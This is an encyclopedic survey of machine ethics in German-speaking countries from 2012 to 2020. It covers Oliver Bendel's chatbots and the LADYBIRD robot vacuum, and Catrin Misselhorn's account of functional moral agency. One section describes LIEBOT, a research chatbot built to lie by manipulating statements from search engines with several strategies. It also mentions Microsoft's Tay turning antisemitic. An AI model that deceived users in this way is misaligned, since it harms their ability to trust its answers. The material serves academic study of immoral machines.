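# Maschinenethik: machine ethics in the German-speaking countries, 2012 to 2020

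## What Maschinenethik is and how it became a field

Maschinenethik, the German word for machine ethics, is the study of whether and how machines can follow moral rules. A small academic field of that name took shape in Switzerland, Germany and Austria between 2012 and 2020. Its best-known example is a robot vacuum cleaner that finds a ladybird in its path. Should the robot suck the insect in or drive round it? If it spares the ladybird, should it also spare a spider? In *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* ("Basic Questions of Machine Ethics"), the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2018) explains why this is a moral question for a machine. The robot moves without human guidance, so it is autonomous in a minimal sense, and the choice is moral because it depends on whether people may kill animals for the sake of a clean floor. Ordinary robot vacuum cleaners cannot make that choice. In this field,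 a moral machine is one whose makers have given it rules or values so that it chooses between options on moral grounds.

The example also shows how Maschinenethik differs from most other ethics of technology, such as debates about what people should do with nuclear reactors. Maschinenethik concerns an ethics for the machine itself, including whether and how anyone can construct machines that make and carry out moral decisions and, for Misselhorn, whether anyone should. Oliver Bendel trained in philosophy and information systems and teaches at the business school of the University of Applied Sciences Northwestern Switzerland. His lecture slides *KI und Robotik* (2018) define the subject more briefly as the morality of partly or fully autonomous machines, and add that the discipline designs things as well as reflecting on them. His own group has built several chatbots and a vacuum cleaner that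 stops for ladybirds.

German academic usage distinguishes *Moral*, which a person has, from *Ethik*, the discipline that studies it. English often treats the two words as one. In the journal *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (APuZ, 2018), Bendel repeats a student's summary that one does ethics but has morals. Leonie Seng points out in *Zur Ethik künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023) that English-language authors use "ethical machine" and "moral machine" interchangeably, but a machine that was ethical in the German sense would have to set up theories, weigh positions and justify them, which is much harder than following a rule about ladybirds. Bendel uses *maschinelle Moral* (machine morality) as others use "artificial intelligence", to name the thing that a discipline studies and simulates. He writes that most moral machines so far resemble human fundamentalists, because they stick rigidly to the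 rules that people have drilled into them.

### The English-language starting points

Bendel recalls in his APuZ essay that for decades scholars mainly asked whether robots could be objects of morality (moral patients), which one can wrong or which might hold rights. In the 2000s, scholars began to ask whether robots could be subjects of morality (moral agents), the source of moral actions. The vocabulary for this question came from American works.

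James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted machines into four kinds in his 2006 essay "The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics". An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has morally relevant effects. Moor's example was the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine or an autopilot, contains no ethics, but its designers have built it to avoid bad outcomes. An explicit ethical agent represents moral categories and uses them to work out what to do. A full ethical agent can make moral judgments and give reasonable justifications for them. Moor counted the average adult human as a full ethical agent and associated this level with consciousness, intentionality and free will. On this scale, an ordinary vacuum cleaner is only an ethical-impact agent. One with a fixed instruction to stop for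 red spotted insects is probably an implicit agent, and it would be an explicit one only if it derived the decision to stop from a stored value such as the protection of animals.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) replaced the four kinds with a graded scheme based on two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to morally relevant facts. Machines low on both have only "operational morality". Their values are built into the design, as with a childproof catch on a gun, and designers and users control them entirely. Machines higher on the scale have "functional morality", which means they can assess some moral features of a situation and respond to them. Full moral agency is at the top of the scale. A machine can advance along one dimension without the other; an autopilot has much autonomy and little moral sensitivity, while the reverse is true of a program that advises doctors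 on ethical conflicts. Wallach and Allen also popularised the three-way division of construction methods that the German authors adopted. Top-down approaches give the machine moral principles, bottom-up approaches let it learn morality from data or experience, and hybrid approaches let it learn within a fixed framework of values.

*Machine Ethics* (2011), edited by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, collected scattered papers, including Moor's. In it, the philosopher Thomas Powers set a standard that many German authors would later accept or attack. In a passage that Seng quotes, Powers says the central question is whether a machine could show "a simulacrum of ethical deliberation". He thought an imitation would be no disgrace, since many humans may do no better.

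In *Roboterethik*, Janina Loh (2019) contrasts the canon of classic texts that English-language authors had produced since the mid-twentieth century with a German-language debate small enough to survey easily. Loh's footnote on that debate lists six works, two of them by Loh.

### From a business dictionary to the bookshops

The German-language field began outside the philosophy departments. In 2012 Bendel wrote an entry on "Maschinenethik" for the *Gabler Wirtschaftslexikon*, a dictionary of business and economics. That October he wrote about the subject for a Swiss IT news site, in *Die Moral der Maschinen* (2012).

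In March 2013 Bendel presented it in Prague at the first conference of PACITA, a European project on technology assessment, which studies the effects of new technologies on society to inform policymakers. His talk used a variant of the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which one can save five people on a railway track by diverting a trolley onto a track with one person on it. In his "robot car problem", a self-driving car faces two unrelated adults and three children on the path and the road. One of his students had written a formula that let the car rate people by features such as age, sex and appearance, and count them. According to Bendel's account in APuZ, the group found both procedures inadequate. Rating people usually means discriminating against some of them, and counting them requires a reason why three people must be worth more than two. Ever since, he has opposed both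 procedures for human accident victims, though he would allow them for animals on the road.

*Über gute und böse Maschinen* (2013), Bendel's article for the Swiss trade magazine *ict*, matches moral theories to kinds of software. An ethics of duty suits rule-based systems, and the programmer ranks any rules that conflict. For example, a drone might be instructed to kill every terrorist and to kill no civilian. If the second rule ranks higher, the drone turns away from a terrorist in a crowd. An ethics of consequences suits formulas that weigh up harm, or groups of interacting software agents. Virtue ethics would need systems that learn, and Bendel doubted that the character they acquired would always lead to good actions. He thought the older theories fit machines well and most modern ones, such as existentialism, less well.

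Misselhorn came to the field from philosophy, also in 2013, with "Robots as Moral Agents", a paper in a collection of German and Japanese views on ethics in science. She later cited it as the source for her analysis of agency along two dimensions, whether a system originates its own behaviour and whether it acts for reasons. The field therefore began in two disciplines within a year, applied information systems and the philosophy of action, and the two approaches remained different.

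Over the next few years, most of the activity came from Bendel. He has run the website maschinenethik.net since 2013, according to his lexicon *300 Keywords Soziale Robotik*. His peer-reviewed article *Wirtschaftliche und technische Implikationen der Maschinenethik* appeared in a business administration journal in 2014. From 2016 to 2018 he published on his machines each year in the spring symposium series of the AAAI, the American association for artificial intelligence.

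Machine ethics reached the German parliament on 22 June 2016, when the Bundestag's committee on the digital agenda held an expert session on robotics. The session was mostly about jobs and industry, but one question was which principles algorithms, including self-learning ones, would use to define decisions as right or wrong. Bendel's written answers, *Auswirkungen der Robotik auf Arbeit, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft* (2016), named duty ethics and the ethics of consequences as the preferred candidates. Self-learning systems worried him more, because they can come under bad influences and draw the wrong conclusions, so their makers might need meta-rules to prevent the worst excesses. He also warned that engineers would use utilitarian principles by default. These often help, he wrote, but they partly offend continental European sensibilities, and merely counting potential victims is not always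 the best solution.

Public meetings could be hostile. In his notes in *Wozu brauchen wir die Maschinenethik?*, Bendel (2019) describes a panel discussion in Hamburg in November 2017 at which a woman in the audience told him that a German must not create evil in order to study it, and that he was a Nazi if he did. He links the attack to his work on a chatbot that lies. He also mentions an unnamed workshop where participants argued about the ladybird robot. His students had wanted an option to have it kill spiders, and participants asked whether an owner should then be able to make it torment cats. Bendel replied that the law already forbids that. The exchange raised a real difficulty, since a machine that carries out its owner's morality needs some limit that the owner does not set.

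Publication sped up in 2018. In February, essays by Misselhorn and Bendel appeared in an issue of APuZ on artificial intelligence. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes APuZ for general readers. Misselhorn's Reclam paperback came out the same year and has since reached a fourth edition. It covers the theory of mind and ethics, then whether machines can be moral agents, and then three areas of use (care of the elderly, weapons and driving).

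Two more books in 2019 examined the field's premises. In *Maschinenethik*, part of a series on media ethics, Rath, Krotz and Karmasin (2019) collected fourteen chapters, mainly by scholars of media, communication, philosophy and education. They asked whether machines need a new ethics, who bears responsibility, and whether the ethical argument should start at the individual or the social level. One contributor, Karsten Weber, called the idea of machine ethics meaningless. Loh's *Roboterethik*, an introduction published by Suhrkamp, gave equal space to robots as moral agents and as moral patients, then covered approaches that reject this division.

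### The Handbuch Maschinenethik

Springer published the *Handbuch Maschinenethik*, edited by Bendel, in mid-October 2019. His announcement, *A Handbook on Machine Ethics* (2019), describes a book of 23 chapters and 469 pages that took three years to produce. According to a later post, *About the "Handbuch Maschinenethik"*, the authors had worked on it since 2017 and submitted chapters continuously until it went to print. Springer put chapters online as they became ready. Bendel's chapter on why the discipline is needed appeared in August 2018, and a revised version replaced it in December 2019.

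The contributors came from machine ethics, robot ethics, the ethics and philosophy of technology, and robot law. They included Loh, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, the criminal lawyers Eric Hilgendorf and Monika Simmler, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz and the Portuguese computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira. The chapters range from foundations, such as Misselhorn's *Maschinenethik und Philosophie* (2019), to single applications. *Autonomes Fahren aus Sicht der Maschinenethik* (Brändle and Grunwald 2019) surveys the ethical questions around self-driving cars, and another chapter deals with sex robots. Most chapters are in German and some in English. A little over a year after publication, Bendel counted 53,000 downloads, a high figure for such a specialised book, though a download doesn't show that anyone used the chapter.

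Bendel called the handbook "in a way" a counterpart to the American research that dominates the discipline, because most of its authors come from Europe and Asia. That description fits the handbook's geography reasonably well, although Scheutz works in the United States, but it fits the ideas less well. Bendel hoped the handbook would stand beside books including those of Wallach and Allen and of the Andersons, and his introduction, *Einleitung* (2019), cites all four and Moor. Of the 27 works in its reference list, 14 are Bendel's own, one of them with co-authors. The only other German-language book on machine ethics in the list is Misselhorn's.

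### Where the field belongs

By then the authors disagreed about what kind of discipline they were practising. German philosophers usually divide applied ethics into *Bereichsethiken*, branches that each cover one area, such as medical ethics or business ethics. Loh distinguishes branches that cover special spheres of human life, such as medicine, war or commerce, from those that cover human dealings with non-human things, such as animals, plants or the environment. Loh puts machine ethics and robot ethics in the second group.

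Bendel resisted this classification, though his position shifted. In the *ict* article of 2013, he wrote that machine ethics could sit either inside information ethics and the ethics of technology or on the same level as the ethics of humans. By 2017, in a text that Loh quotes, he ranked it beside human ethics. The APuZ essay of 2018 calls it a counterpart to human ethics or merely an exceptional case of applied ethics, which is less firm than Loh's summary suggests. His two reasons for resisting the classification stayed the same. Medical ethics and business ethics study the morality of people, whereas in machine ethics the subject of morality is a machine. The other branches only reflect, while machine ethics, together with AI and robotics, also produces the subjects it reflects on.

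Loh argues that ethics has examined human action since Aristotle, so an ethics of machines has to be an ethics for the people who deal with them. Because robots are only one kind of machine, Loh treats robot ethics as a special field of machine ethics and a *Bereichsethik* within it. Loh's working definition of a robot, which extends one that Misselhorn proposed in 2013, requires a body, a processor, sensors, moving parts, at least apparent autonomy and a physical influence on the surroundings. Chatbots do not meet this definition, so most of what Bendel's group had built belongs to machine ethics but not to robot ethics.

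Misselhorn instead distinguishes artificial morality from machine ethics. Artificial morality, her counterpart to artificial intelligence, is the technical project of enabling artificial systems to decide and act morally. Machine ethics is the philosophical reflection on that project, and in her book she classes it as applied ethics. She does not always keep to this distinction. She opens her APuZ essay by saying that machine ethics itself aims to develop moral machines. Rath and colleagues also conclude that machine ethics is a *Bereichsethik*, one that keeps to the principles of practical philosophy, but they place it within media ethics. Seng objects that such a broad notion of media makes it hard to say what would fall outside media ethics.

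How machine ethics is classified determines what counts as a contribution and who is responsible for the content of the rules. Bendel writes that a machine ethics that never attempts anything concrete does not deserve the name, a standard that would exclude much of the volume by Rath and colleagues. In his view, a machine ethicist asked whether a care robot should be able to help a patient die leaves the moral question to medical ethics and works on how a robot could refuse such an order on moral grounds. He considers it more important for the discipline to implement well-founded rules than to justify them itself. For Misselhorn, the subject includes the question of whether a machine should make the decision at all, which solving the implementation does not answer.

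If no machine can be a subject of morality, Bendel's discipline would have nothing to study, unless one accepts his defence that talk of machine morality may be metaphorical, as talk of intelligence was in the early decades of AI. Loh's definition would still apply, because people would still have to decide how to build and treat robots. That is a considerable advantage in a country where, as Loh reports, some academic philosophers still complained that robot ethics was not real ethics because ethics deals only with human action.

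Recognition also mattered in practice. The German transport ministry appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, which presented twenty theses in June 2017. The commission included an auxiliary bishop but, as Bendel noted with some bitterness, no machine ethicist.

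## The machines built by Oliver Bendel's group

The robot car problem led Bendel to rule out some applications of machine ethics. His student's formula had rated and counted possible accident victims, and he rejected doing either to people. In a newspaper interview reported in *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengrösse* (Straumann, 2016), he called the car unsuitable for applied machine ethics, at least where human lives are at stake. He was working instead on how cars could avoid hitting animals. He still found dilemmas useful for thinking, and *Robots between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* (Bendel, 2015) applied classic ones to chatbots, robots, drones and self-driving cars. But his group built machines for situations in which a few rules were enough.

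Bendel writes in *LADYBIRD* (2017) that rating animals by size, appearance and species is "much less problematic" than rating people, especially where there are rational and ethical grounds for protecting a species. He thinks counting animals is also possible and sometimes useful. He relies largely on the expectation that few people will object. He concedes that human preferences are not very principled, since many people would sooner drive over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten. He hopes machines might make the discussion more rational, because ugly or rare animals deserve protection too. Someone who thinks all animals have equal claims would still find in these ratings the discrimination that Bendel objected to in the formula for people.

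Bendel's *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines* (2016) calls the kind of machine he wanted a "simple moral machine". Such a machine follows a few rules in the standard situations for which its makers developed it, or decides by comparing a situation with stored cases. Examples would be a photo drone that doesn't photograph people, a wind turbine that stops for birds, and a 3D printer that recognises gun parts and doesn't print them. Complex moral machines, such as drones that kill, face many morally charged situations, and Bendel remarks that people tend to fail in those as well. A designer can make a complex machine simple by narrowing its task. For example, a car doesn't have to compare human lives if it always brakes for people and weighs up only how hard to brake for animals.

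At his university, the FHNW, Bendel usually picked a situation, wrote down rules or sketched a design, and offered it as a project to students, mostly in business informatics. The students built a prototype under his supervision, with no budget for the first two chatbots. Bendel published the results and later collected them in the *Handbuch*.

### GOODBOT: a chatbot for users in distress

In 2012 a student working on Bendel's behalf typed sentences such as "I want to kill myself" and "I want to cut myself" into various chatbots. Most responded inappropriately, according to *A Look Back at GOODBOT*, a later post on the project. The chatbots were scripted programs, many of them on company websites, with stored answers about products and a little small talk. The US Army's chatbot, SGT STAR, did better and mentioned the national suicide prevention line. Bendel wanted a bot that would also find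 the right number for the user's country. An emergency number usually works in only one country, as Bendel (2013) explained in a Swiss business newspaper before the project began.

In the same article he set out seven "meta-rules" for the new chatbot:

1. It makes clear to the user that it is a machine.
2. It takes the user's problems seriously and helps where it can.
3. It does not hurt the user by its looks, gestures or words.
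4. It does not lie, or it makes clear that it is lying.
5. It does not moralise, and it may indulge in "cyber-hedonism", by which Bendel means witty, entertaining company.
6. It does not spy on the user or evaluate the conversation.
7. After a while it nudges the user back to reality.

Some of these rules conflict. Telling the truth can hurt the user, and looking up a user's IP address to find the right emergency number is arguably spying. The students who built GOODBOT therefore amended two rules. The bot could now lie if the truth would hurt the user, and it could evaluate conversations, but only to improve its own statements and questions. Bendel had already allowed one exception, which was that the bot should not send users back to reality while they were discussing a real problem.

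*The GOODBOT Project*, Bendel's account in the online magazine Telepolis, explains how the prototype worked. Three students built it in 2013 and 2014 with Verbot, a free program for making chatbots, and it ran on a local computer. It first asks for the user's name, age, gender, place of residence and circumstances, and may classify someone as critical based on age and work situation. It then scores everything the user types. Many inputs are neutral, but words that the designers associated with distress change the total. GOODBOT acts as an ordinary chatbot unless the total enters the risky range, where it escalates through three levels. On the lower two, it asks further questions and tries to calm or console the user. On the highest, if there is an internet connection, it offers to open the website of an emergency hotline that matches the user's IP address. *Das GOODBOT-Projekt* (2018), Bendel's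 chapter in the *Handbuch*, instead says that the bot names an emergency number at this level and encourages the user to seek human help.

The IP address solves the problem of national numbers only for users who are online. A more serious weakness is that the designers had to guess which words a desperate person would use. Someone who expressed despair in other words could stay below the threshold and go on chatting with an ordinary bot. Bendel called for systematic testing in 2013. In 2016 he still listed extensive testing as a condition for using the bot where errors could have serious consequences, and he admitted that some functions were only rough outlines. The project showed that students could program a graded response to distress, but not how often the bot would recognise a user in danger or whether its answers would help.

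*A Look Back at GOODBOT* also revisits Bendel's 2013 discussion of connecting such chatbots to an automatic police call. The post describes this as risky and hard to implement with today's millions of users, but says that offering support and giving out an emergency number "still seem to be effective". It cites no study of users to support that judgment.

### LIEBOT: building an immoral machine

Bendel reversed GOODBOT's rule against lying for his next chatbot, called LIEBOT in English and *Lügenbot* in German. He had the idea in 2013, and his student Kevin Schwegler built the prototype in 2016. Bendel classes it as a "Munchausen machine", a system that uses natural language and tells untruths, named after the baron known for his tall stories.

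*Das LIEBOT-Projekt* (2020), another of Bendel's *Handbuch* chapters, explains that LIEBOT takes statements from various sources, treats them as true and, with a certain probability, manipulates them using one of several strategies. There were seven strategies, according to Bendel's lecture slides *Softwareroboter in der Informationsgesellschaft* (2017). The program has interfaces to search engines and uses WordNet, a database of English words with their synonyms, opposites and related terms. For two subjects it also has its own stock of lies, half-truths and distortions. The strategies can turn these into new lies, but the program does not always apply a strategy, so an original lie sometimes reaches the user unchanged. To help users spot the deception, an animated face blushes with one kind of lie, and its nose grows like Pinocchio's with another.

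In the summer of 2016, LIEBOT output the statement that Donald Trump was president of the United States, which it had derived in several steps from information on Yahoo and which became true the following January. LIEBOT was designed only to produce statements that differed from its sources at the time, so its ability to identify falsehoods was limited by the accuracy of those sources.

In *The Liebot Project*, Bendel, Schwegler and Richards (2016) stated that they aimed to build a chatbot that lies and to find out what immoral machines might be good for and what dangers they pose. Bendel wanted to prove that a lying machine was feasible. In ICTkommunikation's *Wenn ein Chatbot zum Lügenbot wird*, he argued that people were in some danger of encountering one. He also expected developers to learn from the Liebot how to build reliable chatbots and voice assistants, and he thought that machine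 ethics needs immoral machines to study as well as moral ones.

The argument from feasibility is the strongest of these, because a working example shows that such a machine can be built. The example also partly answers the woman in Hamburg who told Bendel that nobody should create evil in order to study it, because LIEBOT's visible blushes made it a poor tool for deception. The benefit for trustworthy systems is harder to assess. Bendel planned to use LIEBOT's results to make his next chatbot more reliable, but a program that distorts statements on purpose does not by itself show how to catch accidental errors.

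Some people object that a program without intentions cannot lie. Bendel replies that LIEBOT's makers programmed the intention into it, so it lies, in a way, on their behalf. He also judges today's language models by intention. A model that invents a fact is not necessarily a Munchausen machine, since an intention is absent or at least hard to prove. A model that somebody has manipulated comes much closer to LIEBOT.

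LIEBOT attracted far more attention than GOODBOT from both journalists and researchers, which Bendel takes as a sign that evil fascinates people even in a rather cute form. LIEBOT stopped working because some of the outside services it depended on disappeared and there was no money for repairs. According to Bendel, it was left on an Amazon server.

### BESTBOT: better recognition, less privacy

In 2017 the group decided to develop GOODBOT further. Bendel (2018) published the plan for its successor, BESTBOT, in the Swiss trade magazine *Netzwoche*. BESTBOT would combine GOODBOT's purpose with LIEBOT's technology. It would run on the web and draw on search engines and public reference works, whereas GOODBOT had only a knowledge base built in-house. These sources would let BESTBOT respond to many more problems but make it less predictable. Bendel thought that was acceptable for a bot designed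 to lie, but not for one designed to give advice.

The main change in BESTBOT was that it would analyze the user's face, through the camera of a laptop or smartphone, as well as the user's text. It could estimate the user's age instead of asking for it, and then use simpler language with a child. Above all, it could compare a person's apparent mood with what the person wrote. If the two agreed, the conversation would continue normally or stay on a low level of escalation. If they conflicted, the bot would have to escalate or de-escalate, but the plan did not specify which. If somebody types a cheerful sentence with a miserable face, or a suicidal one with a smile, the bot needs a rule about which signal to act on, and missing real distress is much worse than responding to distress that isn't there.

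The students' prototype of BESTBOT followed in 2018. Bendel, Studer and Richards (2019), in *The Bestbot project*, report that it combines text analysis with facial and emotion recognition, and they call these "powerful tools for problem identification". They also describe it as a moral machine with some immoral implications, because of its effect on privacy.

Bendel had spelled out those implications in *Netzwoche*. Strangers might access the stored data and combine them into a personality profile. Faulty sensors or algorithms could lead to false conclusions, and guesses about gender could become stereotyped. Users are often at home or at school, where they expect to be unobserved. Allowing nicknames protects them only a little, because facial recognition can identify many people from pictures online. Operators ought to tell users about the analysis, or have the bot explain it in conversation,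 but some would resist for fear that users would switch the camera off. Bendel concluded that his group had to find a way for BESTBOT to keep GOODBOT's rule against spying.

GOODBOT's builders had already loosened that rule so that the bot could evaluate what people typed, and BESTBOT extended the evaluation to faces. A machine needs information about a person to recognise their distress, so the second meta-rule, which requires the bot to help, conflicts with the sixth, which bans spying. A programmer might rank help higher, but that would leave very little of the ban.

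### LADYBIRD and the annotated decision tree

The robot vacuum cleaner LADYBIRD posed fewer problems of this kind, and Bendel used it to explain his design method, the annotated decision tree. Ordinary decision trees, which are common in economics and computer science, consist of questions, usually answered "yes" or "no", that lead to further questions and finally to a decision. An annotated decision tree maps a machine's choices in this way and gives the moral reason for each branch beside it.

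*Annotated Decision Trees* describes how to make such a tree. The designer defines the machine, picks a single task and states the goal, such as saving lives or avoiding injuries. The next step is to list the possible final decisions, followed by the opening question. The designer then works back and forth, adding new questions and assumptions as existing ones suggest them. Each question should be unambiguous and must be answerable with the machine's sensors. Ten to twenty questions are manageable. Finally, the designer checks the whole tree for loops, dead ends and errors.

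For LADYBIRD the task is vacuuming. Put together from Bendel's descriptions in the 2016 and 2017 papers, the tree and its reasons run as follows:

| Question | If no | If yes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there anything in the robot's path? | Carry on vacuuming. | Ask whether it is an animal. | Cleaning is the robot's job, and only an exception calls for a further decision. |
| Is it an animal? | Consider other factors. | Ask about its size. | Many people believe that one should not hurt or kill animals. |
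| Is it small enough for the robot to suck in? | No need to shut down. | Ask what kind of animal it is. | A cat is in no danger from the suction, but a ladybird is. |
| Is it a kind that the robot should spare? | Suck it in. | Stop and, if necessary, inform the user. | Ladybirds are slow, well liked and useful against aphids. Some owners want to be rid of spiders, woodlice and flies. |

The designer numbers the comments in the finished diagram and sorts them by type. Moral comments are required, and others may concern economic efficiency or safe operation.

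Bendel calls LADYBIRD's moral assumptions "crude and simple", and he admits that sucking in spiders contradicts the animal-friendly approach. The tree shows that this contradiction enters at the last question, and anyone who disagrees can change that branch and leave the rest alone. The tree also shows how rigid such machines are. Bendel mentions that even useful insects can become a plague that people have to act against, but his tree ignores how many insects there are, so the robot would stop for every ladybird even during a plague.

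The 2016 paper includes only one drawn tree, for a self-driving car, and it gives the ladybird less protection. The car checks for objects less than 40 metres ahead, though Bendel says a formula should replace this figure because the right distance depends on speed. The car makes an emergency stop for a human being. It should also avoid collisions with larger animals and give special consideration to rare ones. It does not brake for insects or molluscs, because doing so would be uneconomical and the car would hardly move in the warmer months. The ladybird's moral claim is presumably the same on the road as on the carpet, but respecting it costs more on the road. The designer of this tree decided in advance that an economic comment would take precedence over a moral one.

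Bendel discusses several weaknesses of the method. Trees can acquire redundant branches, and a diagram has little room for ethical argument, so the argument has to go into a separate document. Designers may have only a layman's understanding of ethics. Morality, at its best, also includes instinct and empathy, which no list of measurable properties captures. Measurements can be uncertain, people can trick the sensors, and the moral part of the program can conflict with the part that operates the robot. For that conflict, he suggests only that future research should fit the trees into an overall architecture.

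The robot had to recognise a ladybird before any of the rules could apply. Bendel proposed combining three checks: colour sensors look for red or yellow, pattern recognition measures the spots, and image recognition identifies the whole animal. The last check is needed because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. According to *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (2019), three students built the prototype in 2017 from ready-made modules, adapting the tree and writing the rules in Java. The small mobile robot could recognise ladybirds "or similar objects" and interrupted its work when one was present. Bendel gives no rate of misses or false alarms in his summary. Both would matter a good deal in a household product, since frequent false alarms would annoy the owner and frequent misses would harm ladybirds.

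### The morality menu

Bendel also used LADYBIRD to answer critics who said that moral machines must fail because the world has no single ethics. He argued that in a home or garden, often only the residents' morality counts. The robot does what its owner would have done, which is why the owner bought it. Manufacturers could sell different models with labels and certificates, like those on fair-trade or organic goods, or adapt a machine to the customer's wishes.

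A morality menu would let owners make such adjustments themselves. For LADYBIRD, Bendel considered a "kill button" for particular animals or a menu that changed the vacuum cleaner's morality more generally. He sketched a version for voice assistants in April 2018. His group later built MOBO, a chatbot with such a menu, and in 2022 applied the idea to Lio, an assistance robot made by the Swiss company F&P Robotics. In that project, CARE-MOMO, people receiving care use sliders on a display to set how the robot should treat them.

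The menu is less rigid than a fixed tree, since a family that likes spiders need not live with a robot that vacuums them up. It also suits care, because patients differ in how they want to be treated and the sliders spare the designer from guessing. It works less well where an owner's choice affects someone who has no access to the display, as with LADYBIRD, where the insects bear the consequences of the setting. Even in the easier cases, the developers choose which questions get a slider and how far each one moves. They therefore still set the limit on the owner's morality that the workshop participants had asked about with their example of tormented cats.

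## Catrin Misselhorn's case for machines that act morally

The moral reasons in LADYBIRD's decision tree belonged to its designers, and it is doubtful whether the vacuum cleaner had any of its own. Catrin Misselhorn holds that a machine can act for moral reasons in a limited sense, even though nobody can hold it responsible for its actions. She bases this claim on the philosophy of action and then considers which moral machines people should want.

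### From behaviour to moral action

Misselhorn treats agency as a matter of degree. A spider crossing a table has a little, and a person with free will and self-consciousness has a great deal. How much agency a system has depends on how far it originates its own behaviour and how far it acts for reasons.

Misselhorn judges whether a system originates its behaviour by using criteria that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004. The system has to interact with its surroundings, start some actions without an outside stimulus, and adapt. In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019), she applies these criteria to a robot that looks after an elderly person at home. Nobody steers the robot from moment to moment, although people wrote its program. It interacts with its user, gives an unprompted reminder when the user forgets a medicine, and changes how it weighs values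 as it learns what the user cares about.

Misselhorn bases her account of acting for reasons on a theory that goes back to David Hume. A reason consists of a belief and a pro-attitude, which is a desire or other attitude in favour of bringing something about. For example, someone goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes the library has a copy. A moral reason has the same two parts, but the pro-attitude is moral. A person might think it good to reduce suffering and believe that a donation would do so.

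Whether a machine can have beliefs and pro-attitudes is controversial. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that it has them if attributing them helps us predict what it will do, so a chess computer "wants" to win if that assumption explains its moves. Misselhorn thinks this makes agency too easy to achieve. It also gives engineers little guidance, because it treats the machine as a black box. Jerry Fodor's theory, in which thinking is computation over the sentences of an inner language, makes agency very hard for machines to achieve. Misselhorn takes a position between the two, requiring internal states that function like beliefs and pro-attitudes but need not feel like anything. She calls them quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and accepts that they get their meaning from programmers and users.

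A system whose quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires concern moral matters is a functional moral agent, roughly what Moor called an explicit ethical agent. It lacks consciousness and free will. Engineers might give a robot a state that functions like guilt, but the robot would not feel its nagging quality. It also could not reflect on its values, justify them or revise them on its own initiative. Misselhorn considers this a strength in a care robot, since a machine that could choose to act immorally would put its user at risk.

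The same deficits mean that machines cannot be responsible for what they do. In *Drei ethische Einwände gegen Killerroboter* ("Three Ethical Objections to Killer Robots"), Misselhorn sets out the usual conditions for responsibility. A person is responsible for an action only if it rests on free will and would not have happened without their contribution. They must also have intended or at least accepted the consequences, and have foreseen them or been able to find out about them with reasonable effort. Machines have no free will, no intentions in the full sense and no real insight into consequences. Moral agency and responsibility normally go together in a healthy adult, but on Misselhorn's account machines can have a reduced form of moral agency without being responsible.

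### Objections to calling the machine an agent

In her book, Misselhorn rejects the objection that the programmer makes the moral decision and the machine merely carries it out. She replies that even chess programs do more than carry out their developers' decisions, since they play far better than their developers. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, started in 2017 with only the rules of the board game Go and became stronger than its predecessor by playing against itself. Its developers could not predict its moves.

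That reply covers systems that search or learn, but LADYBIRD's designers had fixed every branch of its tree. Misselhorn herself describes a noughts and crosses program that lists all 255,168 possible games and reads off the best move, and she says most people wouldn't call this intelligent. A robot that reads a moral answer off a complete tree does not seem to decide much either. Even a chess program gets the aim of winning from its developers, and in ethics people often disagree about the aim itself.

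Karsten Weber goes further in the volume by Rath and colleagues, where he treats autonomy and morality as matters of ascription and concludes that machine ethics is meaningless in both concept and content. Misselhorn concedes part of the premise. In *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), she wrote that functional moral agents are moral agents only "relationally", because their status depends on human purposes and interpretations. She compares them to ChatGPT, which has never encountered an apple, although people understand its sentence "apples are healthy" perfectly well.

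It remains disputed whether an ascribed status is empty. Suppose two care robots both leave a resting user alone, the first because it runs on a fixed timer and the second because it has stored the user's wish for independence and acts on it. If the user starts to worry more about her health and tells both robots, only the second changes its behaviour. The explanation "it leaves her alone because she values independence" is therefore true only of the second robot, whatever anyone ascribes to either. This answers the charge that such talk has no content. Weber's objection still has some force against the word "moral", because the stored wish has moral significance only for people. Bendel can give up that word more easily, since he allows that talk of machine morality may be metaphorical, but his defence also establishes less than Misselhorn wants.

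Matthias Rath's chapter in the same volume is about responsibility, and in its title he asks whether artificial "moral actors" point to a real problem or are a diversion. In the introduction, Rath and his co-editors write that machine ethics, in any non-trivial sense, is always an ethics of humans with regard to machines. They discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became fascist and antisemitic while talking with users, and ask whether the programmers, the users or Tay itself should answer for that. Misselhorn's conditions exclude Tay and leave only the humans, so she and the editors nearly agree on this point.

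They could still disagree about how the word "agent" affects the public. Misselhorn shares the worry to some extent, and warns that the label "artificial morality" could give machines an acceptance they do not deserve. But talk of a machine's values can also draw attention to human choices. A carmaker might set a few technical parameters so that a car protects passengers at the expense of pedestrians, without ever declaring this a moral decision. Someone who asks which values the car follows is more likely to discover this than someone who regards the car as a mere tool. The talk distracts from human choices, however, if nobody goes on to ask who set the values.

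A Kantian objection is harder to answer. Julchen Brieger argues in the same volume that no machine can act in a Kantian way, and Misselhorn also suspects that the idea of a Kantian machine is contradictory. For Kant, morality is a practice among beings who set their own ends and can demand reasons from one another. A functional moral agent cannot take part in that practice, even if it always gives the right answer. The objection is a reason to delegate few moral decisions to machines, and it helps explain why Misselhorn wants to judge each area of use separately, though it does not refute her claim about functional agency.

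### Whose values should a care robot follow?

The method of construction also depends on the area of use. A top-down system starts from a principle that actions with a certain feature are wrong, establishes that a particular action has that feature, and infers that the action is wrong. Abstract principles are difficult to apply to particular situations. The consequences of an action have no natural end, so a utilitarian machine needs a way to determine when to stop calculating them. Any new piece of information might also be morally relevant, which is the philosophical version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. Misselhorn thinks these difficulties rule out a complete system of moral rules but not a partial one for a limited area.

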